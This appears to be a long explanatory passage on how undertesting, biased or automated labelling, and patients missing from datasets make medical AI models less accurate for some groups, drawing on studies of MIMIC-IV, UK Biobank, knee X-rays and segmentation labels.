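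A group can therefore be undertested even when overall testing rates are equal. If one group has twice as much disease and doctors test both groups at the same rate, they are probably undertesting the sicker group. The labels can still be correct despite undertesting if the patients who miss out on a test are all healthy, since zero is the right label for them.

### How 100 cases become 80 and 60

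Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each contain 100 people with an infection. Doctors test 80 of the infected people in Group A and 60 of those in Group B. The records then show an infection rate of 8% in Group A and 6% in Group B, although the true rate is 10% in both.

A model trained on these records will learn the false difference if its inputs include the patient's group or anything that reveals it. If, within each group, doctors miss the same share of cases at every level of risk, the model will predict 0.8 times the true risk for each Group A patient and 0.6 times the true risk for each Group B patient. Checking the model against the same records won't expose the error.

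Now suppose the hospital tests everyone with a predicted risk of at least 15%. Of two patients with a true risk of 20%, the one from Group A scores 16% and gets a test, while the one from Group B scores 12% and doesn't. Patients in Group A reach the cut-off at a true risk of about 19%, and patients in Group B at 25%.

Every infected patient whose predicted risk is too low to get a test is recorded as healthy. If testing reaches only 50 of the next 100 cases in Group B, a model retrained on those records will estimate the group's risks at half their true values, and patients in the group will then need a true risk of 30% to get a test. Chang and colleagues warn of this feedback loop. It remains a hypothesis, since they simulated models trained on biased labels but did not follow one through repeated rounds of testing and retraining.

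### When undertesting causes a performance gap

Chang and colleagues measured AUC within each group and how often a model ranks an ill patient from one group above a healthy patient from the other. That rate should be the same whichever group the ill patient comes from. Both measures depend only on the order of the scores, so a model can understate a group's risk without changing its AUC for that group. For example, multiplying every score in Group B by 0.6 doesn't change the order within Group B.

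The proofs assume that the inputs fully determine who is ill, and that doctors test everyone above some cut-off and a small random share of the people below it. Under these assumptions, whether a gap appears depends on how the groups differ.

If both groups have the same mix of inputs, and the same inputs imply the same risk in each group, the model can't distinguish the groups, so undertesting causes no gap between their predicted risks. In the example above, the model would predict an average risk of 7% for both groups, which still understates everyone's risk. Chang and colleagues consider this case unlikely in practice, because medical inputs usually contain some information about a patient's group.

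The groups might instead differ in their inputs, such as average blood pressure, while patients with the same inputs still have the same risk in either group. If doctors undertest the lower-risk group, the gap shrinks to zero with enough data, but a gap can open if they undertest the higher-risk group.

This asymmetry comes from patients at risk levels where doctors would test one group but not the other. As risk rises within this range, more of the patients come from the higher-risk group. If doctors don't test that group, they miss a larger share of cases as risk rises, and the model can learn to rank sicker patients below healthier ones. If they don't test the lower-risk group, they miss a smaller share of cases as risk rises, so the model still ranks sicker patients higher.

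In the remaining case, the groups have the same inputs, but those inputs imply different risks. For example, women and men having a heart attack can have different symptoms. Given enough data, there is no gap if the model knows the patient's group and doctors weigh the symptoms correctly for each group. This holds even if doctors require a higher risk before testing women, because the women at highest risk still get tested first. A gap can open if doctors judge women by men's symptoms, because the women who go untested may then be among the most ill.

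### What the simulations found

Chang and colleagues simulated patients, each with ten inputs, to see how large the gaps could be. They trained models on 2,000 patients, checked the predictions against the true condition of 20,000 others, and repeated this 100 times for each scenario.

In the scenario where only the inputs differed, the AUC with complete testing was 0.990 for the higher-risk group and 0.983 for the lower-risk group. When doctors undertested the higher-risk group most severely, the AUCs fell to 0.900 and 0.850, so the gap grew from 0.7 to 5.0 percentage points. The gap in ranking between groups grew from 3.9 to 16.6 points. When doctors undertested the lower-risk group instead, the AUC gap stayed at about one point, even when they missed nearly all of that group's cases.

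The group that doctors had tested fully had the lower AUC. One model served both groups, so bad labels in the undertested group made predictions worse for the fully tested group. An auditor who assumed that the group with the lower AUC had the worse labels would check the wrong group's labels.

Gaps were much larger when the groups' symptoms differed. In one extreme scenario, AUC was 0.71 for the undertested group and 0.977 for the other. But severe undertesting also produced a gap of 14.3 points when the symptoms were the same, although the theory predicts none. The theory assumes unlimited data, whereas a strict testing cut-off leaves few recorded cases to learn from. Developers with a few thousand records may therefore still see a gap under conditions where the theory rules one out.

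### Testing rates in hospital data

Chang and colleagues also looked for disparate censorship in MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that researchers often use to train medical AI. They compared 337,630 admissions of White patients with 80,293 admissions of Black patients. Black patients were less likely to get each of seven common tests, and the rates for two other common tests did not differ significantly. Black patients had a blood count in 68.2% of admissions, compared with 73.7% for White patients, and a blood culture in 13.0%, compared with 15.2%.

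These are raw rates, so they show disparate censorship but not undertesting. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, came closer to comparing patients at equal risk. They used emergency department visits to the Boston hospital and to the University of Michigan's hospital. In Boston, White patients were 9.1 percentage points more likely to get a blood count, but their median age was nine years higher, and triage nurses rated them as more urgent on average.

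The team therefore paired each Black patient's visit, where possible, with a White patient's visit at the same hospital. Both patients had the same age, sex, main complaint and triage score. This gave 94,320 matched visits in Boston and 141,510 in Michigan. The table shows how much more often White patients got each test, in percentage points.

| Test | Boston | Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Blood count | +1.7 | +2.0 |
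| Metabolic panel (blood chemistry) | +1.5 | +1.9 |
| Blood culture | +0.9 | +0.7 |
| Troponin (a marker of heart damage) | −2.1 | −2.2 |

Matching shrank the blood count gap in Boston to about a fifth of its original size, so most of the raw difference went with differences in who came in and why. The gap for troponin ran the other way, with Black patients about two percentage points more likely to get the test, so they were not tested less for everything. If the matched patients were at equal risk, a heart attack model that counted untested patients as healthy would miss slightly more cases among White patients.

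Matching on triage scores might hide some bias, because nurses could underrate the urgency of Black patients' problems, but the team got similar results without the scores. White patients were also more likely than Black patients to be admitted to hospital, by 2.7 percentage points in Boston. Some of the testing gaps narrowed when the team looked separately at patients who were admitted and those who went home, but the decision to admit may itself be biased.

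Without true diagnoses, the study can't show whether Black patients got too few blood counts or White patients got too many. It also can't show that the matched patients were equally ill, or measure how much worse a model trained on these records would work for either group. In Boston, matching left out about half of Black patients' visits and four-fifths of White patients' visits.

The differences between the matched groups are also much smaller than those in the invented example. In Boston, 9.5% of Black patients' visits included a blood culture, compared with 10.3% of White patients' visits, a relative difference of about 8%. If doctors missed infections in the same proportion, a recorded rate of 8% in one group would correspond to about 7.4% in the other, rather than the 6% in the example. The team argues that small differences could still matter because so many diagnoses depend on these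 tests. That is reasonable, but the study does not support assuming a large effect on any particular model.

### When the bias reverses

The choice to record untested patients as healthy matters as much as the doctors' behaviour. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, showed that leaving those patients out of the training data can cause "bias reversal", where the more a decision-maker disfavours a group, the more the model favours it.

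The earlier example can show both results if we add the number of people tested. Suppose doctors test 400 people in Group A but only 200 in Group B, because they set a higher threshold for testing Group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Truly infected | 100 | 100 |
| Tested | 400 | 200 |
| Tested and infected | 80 | 60 |
| Infection rate, untested recorded as healthy | 8% | 6% |
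| Infection rate, untested left out | 20% | 30% |

The true rate is 10% in each group, but a model trained on everyone would rate Group B as less risky than Group A, and a model trained only on tested patients would rate it as more risky. If the hospital used the second model to decide whom to test, Group B would get more tests than Group A.

Rambachan and Roth's main example is police searches, in which an officer finds out whether someone is carrying contraband only by searching them. The officer sees things that never reach the data, such as how the person behaved. In medical terms, let μ be a patient's average risk given their group and everything in the record, and let u be the extra risk that a doctor can see but the record doesn't show. The doctor orders a test if μ + u is at least c, so the average risk among tested patients with the same record is

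μ + E[u | u ≥ c − μ].

The second term is the error in a model trained only on tested patients. Raising the bar c for one group increases this term, because only patients in that group who look especially ill get tested. The model links their illness to what is in their records, so it overestimates the risk of everyone in the group with a similar record.

Police bias works in the opposite direction, because officers apply a lower bar to the group they disfavour and search more of its members. The people searched are then closer to a typical sample of the group, so the model's estimate of the group's risk falls. Rambachan and Roth use hiring as their example of a higher bar. If a biased manager hires only outstanding candidates from one group, a model trained on employees' performance will predict better performance from that group's applicants. In both cases, the model's predictions become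 more favourable to the disfavoured group.

One study tested the idea on records of New York City police searches from 2008 to 2013. It hid the results of half the searches and varied the share of African Americans in the other half from 80% to 95%. As this simulated bias grew, a model trained only on the searches with visible results put fewer African Americans in the half it ranked as riskier. A model trained with the hidden searches counted as finding nothing put more African Americans in that half, and so did a model trained to predict the decision to search.

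### Which result applies to a medical model?

Rambachan and Roth prove that a model inherits doctors' bias when developers record untested patients as healthy, a practice they note is common in some medical applications. When developers instead leave untested patients out of the data, bias reversal occurs only if doctors notice signs of illness that the record lacks, they require stronger signs of illness before testing one group, and the test is equally accurate for everyone.

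These conditions might hold for a doctor who takes one group's complaints less seriously and orders a test only when the patient looks very unwell. They would not hold if patients went untested because they couldn't get an appointment, for reasons unrelated to how ill they were. The tested patients would then be no sicker than untested patients with the same record, and the model would not overestimate the group's risk. Rambachan and Roth also caution that stereotyping, or less accurate judgement of one group, might lead to different results. If the model can't use the patient's group as an input, the result depends on how well the other inputs reveal the group.

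The two theories also rest on different assumptions about what doctors know. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens assume that the record contains every direct cause of the illness, whereas bias reversal requires doctors to know something that isn't in the record. Real doctors usually know more than the record contains, since they can see the patient. But training a model only on tested patients discards most of the data and may make the model badly wrong about untested patients, so inherited bias is probably the more common problem in medicine. Some researchers try to estimate the missing diagnoses instead, as Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026) did for chronic kidney disease in *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*.

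### When everyone gets a blood test

A study that tests everyone can show what ordinary records miss. UK Biobank, a long-running British research project, took blood from its participants when they enrolled between 2006 and 2010, whether or not a doctor thought they needed a test. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compared the results with the medical records of 186,449 participants. Among people with blood sugar in the diabetes range, 19% had no record of diabetes. The share with no record was 32% for poor kidney function and 62% for anaemia.

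Jeong and colleagues then trained one set of models on recorded diagnoses and another on the blood results, using the same inputs. Each model chose the 10% of undiagnosed people who most needed a test. The models trained on diagnoses found 23% to 29% fewer people with abnormal results, depending on the condition.

For diabetes, the whole difference came from non-white participants. The model trained on diagnoses found 32% of their unrecorded cases, and the model trained on blood results found 89%. The second model found more mainly because it chose 74% of non-white participants without a diagnosis for testing, while the first chose 26%. About 3% of the non-white people it chose had diabetes-range results, compared with 2.6% of all undiagnosed non-white participants, so it did little better than choosing at random within that group. Part of the difference may also come from the test, which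 measures HbA1c, because South Asian and Black people can have higher HbA1c than White people at the same blood sugar.

Anaemia showed the opposite pattern. Among people with low haemoglobin, 57% of non-white participants already had a record of anaemia, compared with 36% of white participants. People in the most deprived areas were also more likely to have a record than people in the least deprived areas. Severity did not explain why doctors later recognised anaemia more often in some groups. Records can therefore understate illness most in groups that are usually better off, so a developer can't assume the direction of the error.

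More testing would not have filled all the gaps. Among people with no record of diabetes whose own family doctor first found a result in the diabetes range, 81% got a diagnosis or a relevant prescription within a year. The equivalent figure was only 37% for poor kidney function and 38% for anaemia. Some doctors may have reasonably judged that a borderline result didn't need a diagnosis, but a model trained on the records would still learn to classify these patients as healthy.

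Checking models against later diagnoses may not reveal the problem either. For anaemia, the model trained to predict diagnoses over the next five years was the best at predicting those diagnoses but the worst at identifying who already had low haemoglobin. A developer who judged the models by later diagnoses would have chosen the one least suited to finding undiagnosed patients.

*Designing Equitable Algorithms* makes a similar comparison for the United States, using a diabetes model and data on 18,000 adults from a national health survey. The survey gives everyone a blood test and asks whether a doctor has ever diagnosed them with diabetes. A model trained on doctors' diagnoses underestimated the risk of diabetes in every racial and ethnic group when compared with a fuller label that counted anyone with either a diagnosis or a positive blood test. Some underestimate was inevitable because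 the fuller label could only add cases, but it was largest for Black, Asian and Hispanic people.

The size of the error matters because doctors could use such a model to decide whom to screen. Earlier research suggests that people typically benefit from screening once their risk of diabetes exceeds 1.5%. A patient whose true risk is 2% but whose predicted risk is 1.2% would not get the blood test, and their record would still show no diabetes.

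## How do the people and programs that assign labels introduce bias?

Unlike a blood sugar test, which gives a number, an X-ray needs interpretation. Even if a hospital scanned every patient, the labels would still depend on the judgement of whoever read the images, or on a program used in their place.

It is cheapest to have one expert label each image, but then all of that reader's mistakes and habits go into the labels. Developers who can afford more use several readers and a rule for combining their labels. The readers can vote, discuss each disputed case until they agree, or have another reader, often a more senior one, settle it (adjudication). CheXpert, a public collection of about 200,000 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital, uses two of these rules for its test data. According to *CheXpert Plus* (2024), two radiologists labelled 1,000 samples and resolved disagreements by consensus.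 Eight radiologists labelled another 500, and the majority vote of five of them determined the final labels.

Experts often disagree about whether a label is correct. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two experts checked the labels of 120 images from MIMIC-CXR, the chest X-ray collection that accompanies the Boston hospital records in MIMIC-IV. One expert rejected 58 labels, the other rejected 49, and at least one of them rejected 71. Both therefore rejected 36 labels and only one rejected the other 35, so they disagreed on at least 29% of the images.

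Some disagreement comes from habit. *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019) gives the example of a borderline enlarged heart. A radiologist writing a patient's report may mention it to be safe, while a radiologist labelling the same image for a dataset may ignore it.

### Why more readers don't remove a shared error

Suppose several readers score the severity of a disease. Reader j's score for patient i in group g is

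Lᵢⱼ = Yᵢ + b_g + eᵢⱼ,

where Yᵢ is the true severity, b_g is an error that all the readers make for that group, and eᵢⱼ is the reader's random error on that image. If the random errors are independent and have variance σ², averaging n readers reduces that variance to σ²/n. With enough readers it almost disappears, but b_g stays exactly as large as it was with one reader.

Majority voting can even make a shared error worse. In the invented example below, each reader spots a disease in 80% of the Group A patients who have it, but in only 40% of those in Group B, where the disease looks different from the textbook pictures. The table shows the share of ill patients whom the panel labels as ill, if the readers err independently.

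| Readers | Group A | Group B | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% | 40 |
| 3 | 90% | 35% | 54 |
| 5 | 94% | 32% | 62 |
| 11 | 99% | 25% | 74 |

A vote amplifies whatever most readers tend to do, which helps Group A and harms Group B. Adding a specialist who sees many Group B patients, or another different kind of reader, might help, but adding more readers with the same training would not.

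High agreement between readers doesn't rule out bias in their labels. If each reader misses 95% of a group's ill patients, any two of them will agree on about 90% of those patients, because they nearly always make the same mistake. Readers who each find 80% of the ill patients will agree on only 68%. A separate test can expose the error for some conditions, as a biopsy can for a suspicious mole, but no such test exists for others, such as pain.

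Random error does less harm to fairness. If it is equally common in every group, it mostly makes the pattern harder for the model to learn and lowers accuracy, although a small group has fewer examples to average it out.

### Knee pain and the standard X-ray grade

Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which dates from the 1950s and was based on White British patients. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than White patients with the same grade. Something outside the knee, such as stress, might be making their pain worse. Or the scale might leave out some painful damage, in which case radiologists who applied it perfectly would agree on the grade but all miss that damage.

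Emma Pierson and colleagues tested the second explanation in a 2021 study, which is the main example in Grote and Keeling's *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (2022). Pierson's team trained a neural network on 25,049 observations, each pairing a knee X-ray with the patient's own pain score for that knee. The score runs from 0 (worst) to 100 and comes from a questionnaire about activities such as straightening the knee. Pain was the main label, but the team also trained the network to predict the radiologists' grade and 18 other features, to steer it towards medically meaningful patterns.

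The team then tested the network on 1,295 other patients, 16% of them Black. Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse on average than those of the rest, nearly all of whom were White. The team compared patients with the same grade, and then patients with the same prediction from the network, to see how much of that gap could be explained by severity.

| Groups compared | Gap in pain score | Explained by the standard grade | Explained by the network |
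|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 points | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 points | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 points | 8% | 30% |

The confidence intervals for the share of the racial gap explained do not overlap, at 3% to 16% for the grade and 33% to 56% for the network. Expert readings of more detailed images also explained little of the gap. About a fifth of the observations also had an MRI scan, and in those the radiologists' MRI scores explained 2% of the gap, compared with 52% for the network.

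Changing the label helped, and so did including Black patients in the training data. A network trained without any Black patients explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, while networks trained on equally large, racially mixed sets of patients explained 4.9 times as much on average.

Patients with higher grades are more likely to get a knee replacement. The team simulated a rule that required both severe pain and severe damage for surgery. When they replaced the grade with the network's rating, keeping the number of "severe" knees the same, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify rose from 11% to 22%.

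### Is reported pain a better label?

Reported pain may itself be biased. Two people with identical knees might report different pain because one is under more stress or does heavier work. Grote and Keeling point out that Pierson's team assumed the cause was inside the knee without giving a causal explanation.

Pain also varies widely at the same grade. *Absence of pain in subjects with advanced radiographic knee osteoarthritis* looked at people with the worst grade in three studies. In the American study that supplied Pierson's data, 5.9% reported no pain, compared with 23.5% and 31.2% in two Korean studies. The American study recruited people who already had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it, which probably explains some of the difference.

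In Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021), Jure Leskovec, one of Pierson's co-authors, answers the objection. He argues that the network received only X-rays as input, so it could not have detected pain that did not come from the knee.

This answers the simplest version of the objection well, because stress that leaves no trace on an X-ray can't help a network predict pain from one. But the trace could be indirect, since a network might infer a patient's race or weight from the image and use it as a cue. When the team adjusted for race, income and education to check for this, the coefficient linking the network's prediction to reported pain fell only slightly, from 0.94 to 0.83. When they adjusted for body mass index, age, recruitment site and several other factors, it was 0.77.

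Leskovec's further claim that the pain "is, in fact, in the knee" goes too far. More than half of the racial gap remained after adjustment for the network's prediction, so stress and other circumstances could still account for much of it. A visible feature can also accompany pain without causing it, and the team could not tell which features the network used. The network's predictions explained just 16% of the variation in pain between individuals, compared with 10% for the grade.

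The study therefore provides much stronger evidence that the grade misses something than about who should have surgery. Deciding that would require testing whether a new knee helps patients whose knees are rated severe by the network but not by the grade. The comparison was possible only because the study recorded patients' own accounts alongside the experts' grades. Measures of health similarly exposed the problem with using cost as a label.

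### Programs that read radiology reports

Few developers can pay experts to label hundreds of thousands of images, so developers often use a program to extract labels from the written reports that hospitals already hold on each scan. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) notes that most CheXpert labels come from such a program. The program applies hand-written rules to the text and marks each of 14 observations, such as a fracture, as present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned.

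Information can go missing twice, first when the radiologist describes the image and again when the program reads the description. For the first step, *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels* compared labels that radiologists gave to about 1,000 chest X-ray studies with labels based on the original reports. Agreement was highest on whether the image showed anything abnormal at all, and even there the F1 score was 69%. (F1 combines the share of findings recovered with the share of claimed findings that are right, and 100% is perfect.)

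Negation causes many of the errors at the second step. "No sign of pneumonia" contains the word "pneumonia", and a program that misses the negation will record the disease. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets* attributes a substantial number of the disagreements between its experts and the public labels to misread context and negation.

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, checked whether these errors differ between groups. They took 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the CheXpert program had labelled "No Finding", with about 200 from each combination of sex and ethnicity. A radiologist read each report, without seeing the X-ray, and judged whether it described a clear scan. The label was correct for only 64.1% of the reports. Accuracy did not differ significantly by sex, ethnicity or the two combined, but it did differ by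 age, and was lowest for patients over 80 and highest for those aged 18 to 40.

The age difference could arise even if the program reads older patients' reports as well as younger patients', because the check covered only reports that the program had called clear, and fewer old people have clear scans. Suppose the program labels 90% of clear reports and 10% of abnormal ones "No Finding", whatever the patient's age. If half of young patients have clear scans, 90% of their "No Finding" labels will be right. If only a tenth of old patients do, 50% of theirs will be. Zhang and colleagues add that older patients often have several illnesses at once, which makes their reports harder for both the radiologist and the program to label.

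Either way, a model trained on these labels is given more old patients than young ones who are sick but marked as healthy. Zhang and colleagues found that their models also performed worst on older patients, and they suggest that the labels may be partly responsible.

Developers can add to the problem when they decide how to treat uncertain labels. Zhang and colleagues counted "uncertain" as "absent" for fractures and collapsed lungs. If radiologists hedge more when a chest already shows a lot of old disease, this choice will hide more illness in older patients.

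### Do language models label more fairly?

Newer labelling programs use language models, which take account of context instead of matching phrases. *CheXbert* (2020) was an early example. Its developers trained it first on labels from the rule-based program and then on a smaller set from radiologists, and it corrected some of the older program's mistakes. However, according to *CheXpert Plus*, it reads at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a report and ignores the rest. This limit could affect groups unequally, because patients with more illnesses probably have longer reports and would lose more text.

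Current models can read much longer documents, and there is some evidence that their labels are fairer. In one comparison of chest X-ray classifiers, gaps between demographic groups were smaller with labels from a large language model than with CheXpert labels for every type of classifier tested, though the gaps did not close. But if the new labels also replace the old ones in the test data, the measured gaps may shrink partly because the classifiers are scored against different labels. A stronger test would repeat Zhang and colleagues' check on the language model's labels, with enough patients in each age group and reports of every kind, not just those marked clear.

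Even labels extracted from radiology reports without error would lack any finding the radiologist left out. Likewise, the language model in the urinary infection study could not find symptoms that nobody had written down.

### When a machine draws the outline

In segmentation, a model outlines an organ or a tumour, which doctors can use to plan surgery or radiotherapy. The label is an outline that someone drew earlier. The usual measure of success is the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the model's outline and the label, divided by the sum of their areas. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

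Drawing outlines on scans by hand is slow, so many datasets include some drawn by a model. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025) compared expert and machine outlines on breast MRI scans from 1,506 cancer patients. The machine's outlines matched the experts' well (a Dice score above 0.8) about 70% as often for patients aged 40 or under as for those 55 or over. Age explained only about 1% of the variation in quality, so the bias is a modest average difference.

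The team trained a new model on the expert outlines, with equal numbers from each age group. Its average Dice score against the expert outlines was 0.730 for the youngest group and 0.770 for the oldest, a gap of 0.040. When the same model was scored against the machine's outlines, the gap was 0.056, or 40% larger. The team calls this a "biased ruler". When it trained a model on the machine's outlines instead, the gap against the expert outlines grew to 0.066. Even the model trained on expert outlines did worse on younger patients, whose tumours were larger and more varied, so better labels would not have removed the gap altogether.

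Poor labels can also make a system appear to work better for one group than another when it does not. *Who Decides if AI is Fair?* describes a case outside medicine, in which speech recognition in India seemed to work differently for urban and rural speakers, but the difference disappeared after careful relabelling.

*False Confidence* (Juni, Feragen and Parikh, 2026), a follow-up study, used a public dataset of neck scans from Duke University. About 40% of the scans have expert outlines, but these depend largely on one expert's judgement, since a researcher without medical training drafted each outline and a single radiologist revised it. A model outlined the remaining scans, and nobody reviewed its outlines.

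Juni and colleagues trained a model on outlines drawn by experts and by a labelling model, and tested it on 76 scans that had expert outlines. The original labelling model was not available, so they trained a substitute on expert outlines, as the original had been, and had it outline the same 76 scans. They scored the tested model's output against both the expert outlines and the substitute's.

| | Against experts | Against the machine |
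|---|---|---|
| Average Dice score | 0.897 | 0.973 |
| Largest gap between age groups (medians) | 0.027 | 0.006 |
| Typical spread within a group | 0.058 | 0.014 |
| Statistically significant differences | 0 of 63 tests | 11 of 63 tests, all for age |

The two models had learned from many of the same expert outlines, so they made similar mistakes and matched each other closely. This inflated the score and removed most of the scatter within each group, so a trivial age gap was statistically significant while a larger one was not. An auditor who looked only at significance would have reported bias on the weaker evidence. The model seemed to work about equally well for all groups, but the test included only about 20 Black patients, so the study could easily have missed a racial gap.

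### Shrinking the outlines for one group

In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) deliberately biased the labels, so they knew the correct ones and could control the amount of bias. Studies of real datasets can't control that amount. Their main experiment used 30,000 photographs of faces, not medical images. They shrank a chosen share of the women's outlines and left the men's unchanged, to imitate an annotator who draws too cautiously for one group. They measured overlap with IoU, the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover.

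With half of the women's outlines shrunk, the model's real performance gap between men and women was 5.5 percentage points, but the gap measured against the altered labels was 11.4. When three-quarters were shrunk, the real gap rose to 17.0 points while the measured gap fell to 10.0. By then the model had learned to draw women's outlines too small, which improved its score against the altered test labels. A developer who had only those labels would have thought the model was getting fairer.

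To look for bias without correct labels, the team trained models on part of the data, ran them on the rest, and flagged pixels where a model confidently contradicted the label. When the team altered half of the women's outlines, the method flagged errors equal to 15.0% of the outlined area for women and about 3% for men. It also showed that the women's outlines were too small. The method detected the bias less clearly when the team altered all of the women's outlines, because the models then learned the error as if it were correct.

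The method is harder to interpret on real medical images. In a set of skin photographs with outlines from several annotators, it flagged 27.2% for darker skin and 13.9% for lighter skin before the team altered anything. The outlines may be worse for darker skin, or lesions may be harder to see on it, and the method can't separate the two causes.

Standard remedies did little for the face model. When all of the women's outlines were altered, the real gap was 21.0 points, and methods designed for random labelling errors left it at 21.1 or more. Those methods give less weight to labels that look out of place, but no label looks out of place when every label in a group has the same error. When half of the outlines were altered, methods that penalise differences between groups left the gap at 5.6 to 5.8 points. These methods worked better on the skin images, cutting a gap of 19.6 points to between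 13 and 14, but they also lowered average overlap.

The team's own method gives the model each image's group during training so that it can learn the two drawing styles separately. After training, the model treats every image as if it came from the group with the better labels. This cut the gap from 21.0 points to 8.9 and raised average overlap from 82.5% to 89.0%. On the skin images, it cut the gap to 6.7 points and also raised average overlap.

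Developers using the method have to know which group has the better labels. Parikh and colleagues also tried choosing that group automatically, by picking the one the model learned most easily early in training. This reduced the gap only to 16.1 points when all of the women's outlines were altered. A group can also be easy to learn because its images are clearer, so they recommend that an expert check the choice. If every group's outlines are wrong, the model will learn the least inaccurate drawing style and apply it to everyone.

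## Who is missing from the data, and what is measured badly?

Correct labels help only the patients whose records are in the dataset. Patients drop out at several points before their records get there, and some groups drop out more than others. The table shows this for two invented groups of 1,000 people, all with the same disease.

| Step | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 1,000 | 1,000 |
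| Reach a hospital | 950 | 850 |
| Go to a hospital that shares its data | 760 | 510 |
| Meet the study's entry criteria | 684 | 408 |
| Agree to take part | 616 | 326 |
| Have a complete record | 476 | 193 |

The groups' retention rates differ by only 10 to 20 percentage points at each step, but Group B ends up as 29% of the dataset despite having half of the disease cases.

### How patients drop out

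Access to care affects when patients enter the data as well as whether they do. Drukker and colleagues suggest that some socioeconomic groups may have sought care for COVID-19 later than others, so their illness was more advanced when they were first scanned. A dataset can therefore include many people from such a group but few of their early cases.

Most datasets come from hospitals that already archive their images and take part in AI research. People who use a small rural hospital may therefore be missing even if they get good care there.

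Entry criteria can remove the sickest patients. Drukker and colleagues give the example of a study that excludes X-rays taken with portable machines, which hospitals tend to use for sicker patients. They also warn about criteria that apply only to people without the disease. If a pneumonia study excludes people with asthma from its healthy group but keeps them in its pneumonia group, a model could learn to treat signs of asthma as signs of pneumonia.

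Researchers exclude some patients from studies for the patients' protection or their own convenience. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) examined trials of AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Five of the 12 trials of heart devices excluded pregnant women, and nearly all the trials excluded children. Many also left out people who did not speak English. Doctors may still use such a device on a pregnant woman in an emergency, without knowing how well it works for her.

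Patients who meet a study's criteria can still refuse to take part. Joining a study that requires several long visits is harder for people who live far away or can't take time off work, and people who distrust researchers are more likely to refuse.

### Why deleting incomplete records is not neutral

Many modelling methods need a value for every input, so developers often delete records with missing values. If each of k fields is filled in for a share p of patients, and values are missing independently across fields, the share of patients with a complete record is pᵏ. A small difference in p between two groups therefore becomes a larger relative difference in their shares of complete records as the number of fields grows.

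In the table, each of five fields is filled in for 95% of Group A and 90% of Group B, which leaves complete records for 77% and 59%. With 20 fields, the shares would be 36% and 12%. In real data, missing values tend to cluster, because a patient who misses one blood test often misses several, so fewer records are usually incomplete than in this example.

Requiring even one field to be filled in can change the racial makeup of a dataset. In the Boston hospital admissions described earlier, excluding those without a blood count would remove 26% of White patients' admissions and 32% of Black patients'.

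Doctors order more tests for people who look very ill, so complete records also overrepresent severe illness. Developers can keep patients with incomplete records by estimating the missing values, but the estimates are based on people who were tested and may be wrong for those who weren't.

### A view from inside data collection

In *Bias by Design?*, Arias-Duart, Cardello and Cortés (2025) describe how gaps of this kind arose in AI4HealthyAging, a Spanish national research project on AI for age-related diseases. Their job was to look for bias in the data that the project's clinical studies were collecting.

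Most participants came from urban areas, largely because the hospitals running the studies were there. One study collected its data at a private hospital, where patients tend to be wealthier or better insured. The healthy people recruited for comparison were younger on average than the patients, because older people without age-related diseases are hard to find. A model trained on these data could learn to recognise old age instead of illness.

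Age also varied with severity among the patients in the Parkinson's study. The median age rose from 64 in the mildest group to 75 in the most severe, which included nobody under 60. This partly reflects how the disease progresses, but it means the training data has no example of severe Parkinson's in a 55-year-old.

In the hearing loss study, most participants had cochlear implants from the same manufacturer, so the results may not apply to people with other implants. The comparison group also had more education than the other groups. Less educated people more often work in noisy places such as factories, so researchers who ignored education could misjudge what caused the hearing loss.

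The study initially classified jobs using a standard list that had no category for homemakers. After the study team added one, it included 35% of the women and none of the men. If staff had left the field blank for these women and a developer had then deleted incomplete records, the dataset would have lost over a third of its women and no men.

Arias-Duart and colleagues relied on interviews and limited metadata, and they did not measure how any of these problems affected a model. Their account is good evidence that such gaps occur in a well-funded project, but it can't show which ones matter most. For instance, a model that never used occupation might work equally well with the original list.

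### Who is in the data behind commercial products?

Outsiders can rarely check a product's data in this way. Abulibdeh and colleagues examined all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025, and could link only 34 to a registered trial. Nine of those trials reported results by subgroup. Three reported race or ethnicity, and none reported language. The team found the trials through links in the FDA's public summaries, so it may have missed some, and companies may hold unpublished results.

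Published studies give more information about radiology products, which make up 78% of the devices. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) covers 545 studies that tested 252 commercial radiology products in the United States or Europe. Only 45 of the studies (8%) reported their patients' race or ethnicity, and eight gave both the number of patients and the product's performance for each group. Newer studies were not significantly more likely than older ones to report performance by sex, age or race.

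Only a small minority of the studies gave racial figures for their datasets. Among those, a typical dataset was 64.8% White, and the next largest group, Asian patients, made up about 14%. It is unknown whether the other 500 datasets were more or less diverse.

Other fields have similar gaps. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* found that 35.8% of AI studies published in leading eye journals from 2020 to 2023 reported race, ethnicity or ancestry, and 58.6% reported sex or gender. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Pediatric AI devices remain rare, face longer FDA review* (2026) reports that only 4.4% of AI devices on the US market are labelled for children, and that nearly 60% of the official statements of what a device is for don't mention patients' age.

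### How a good average can hide a failure

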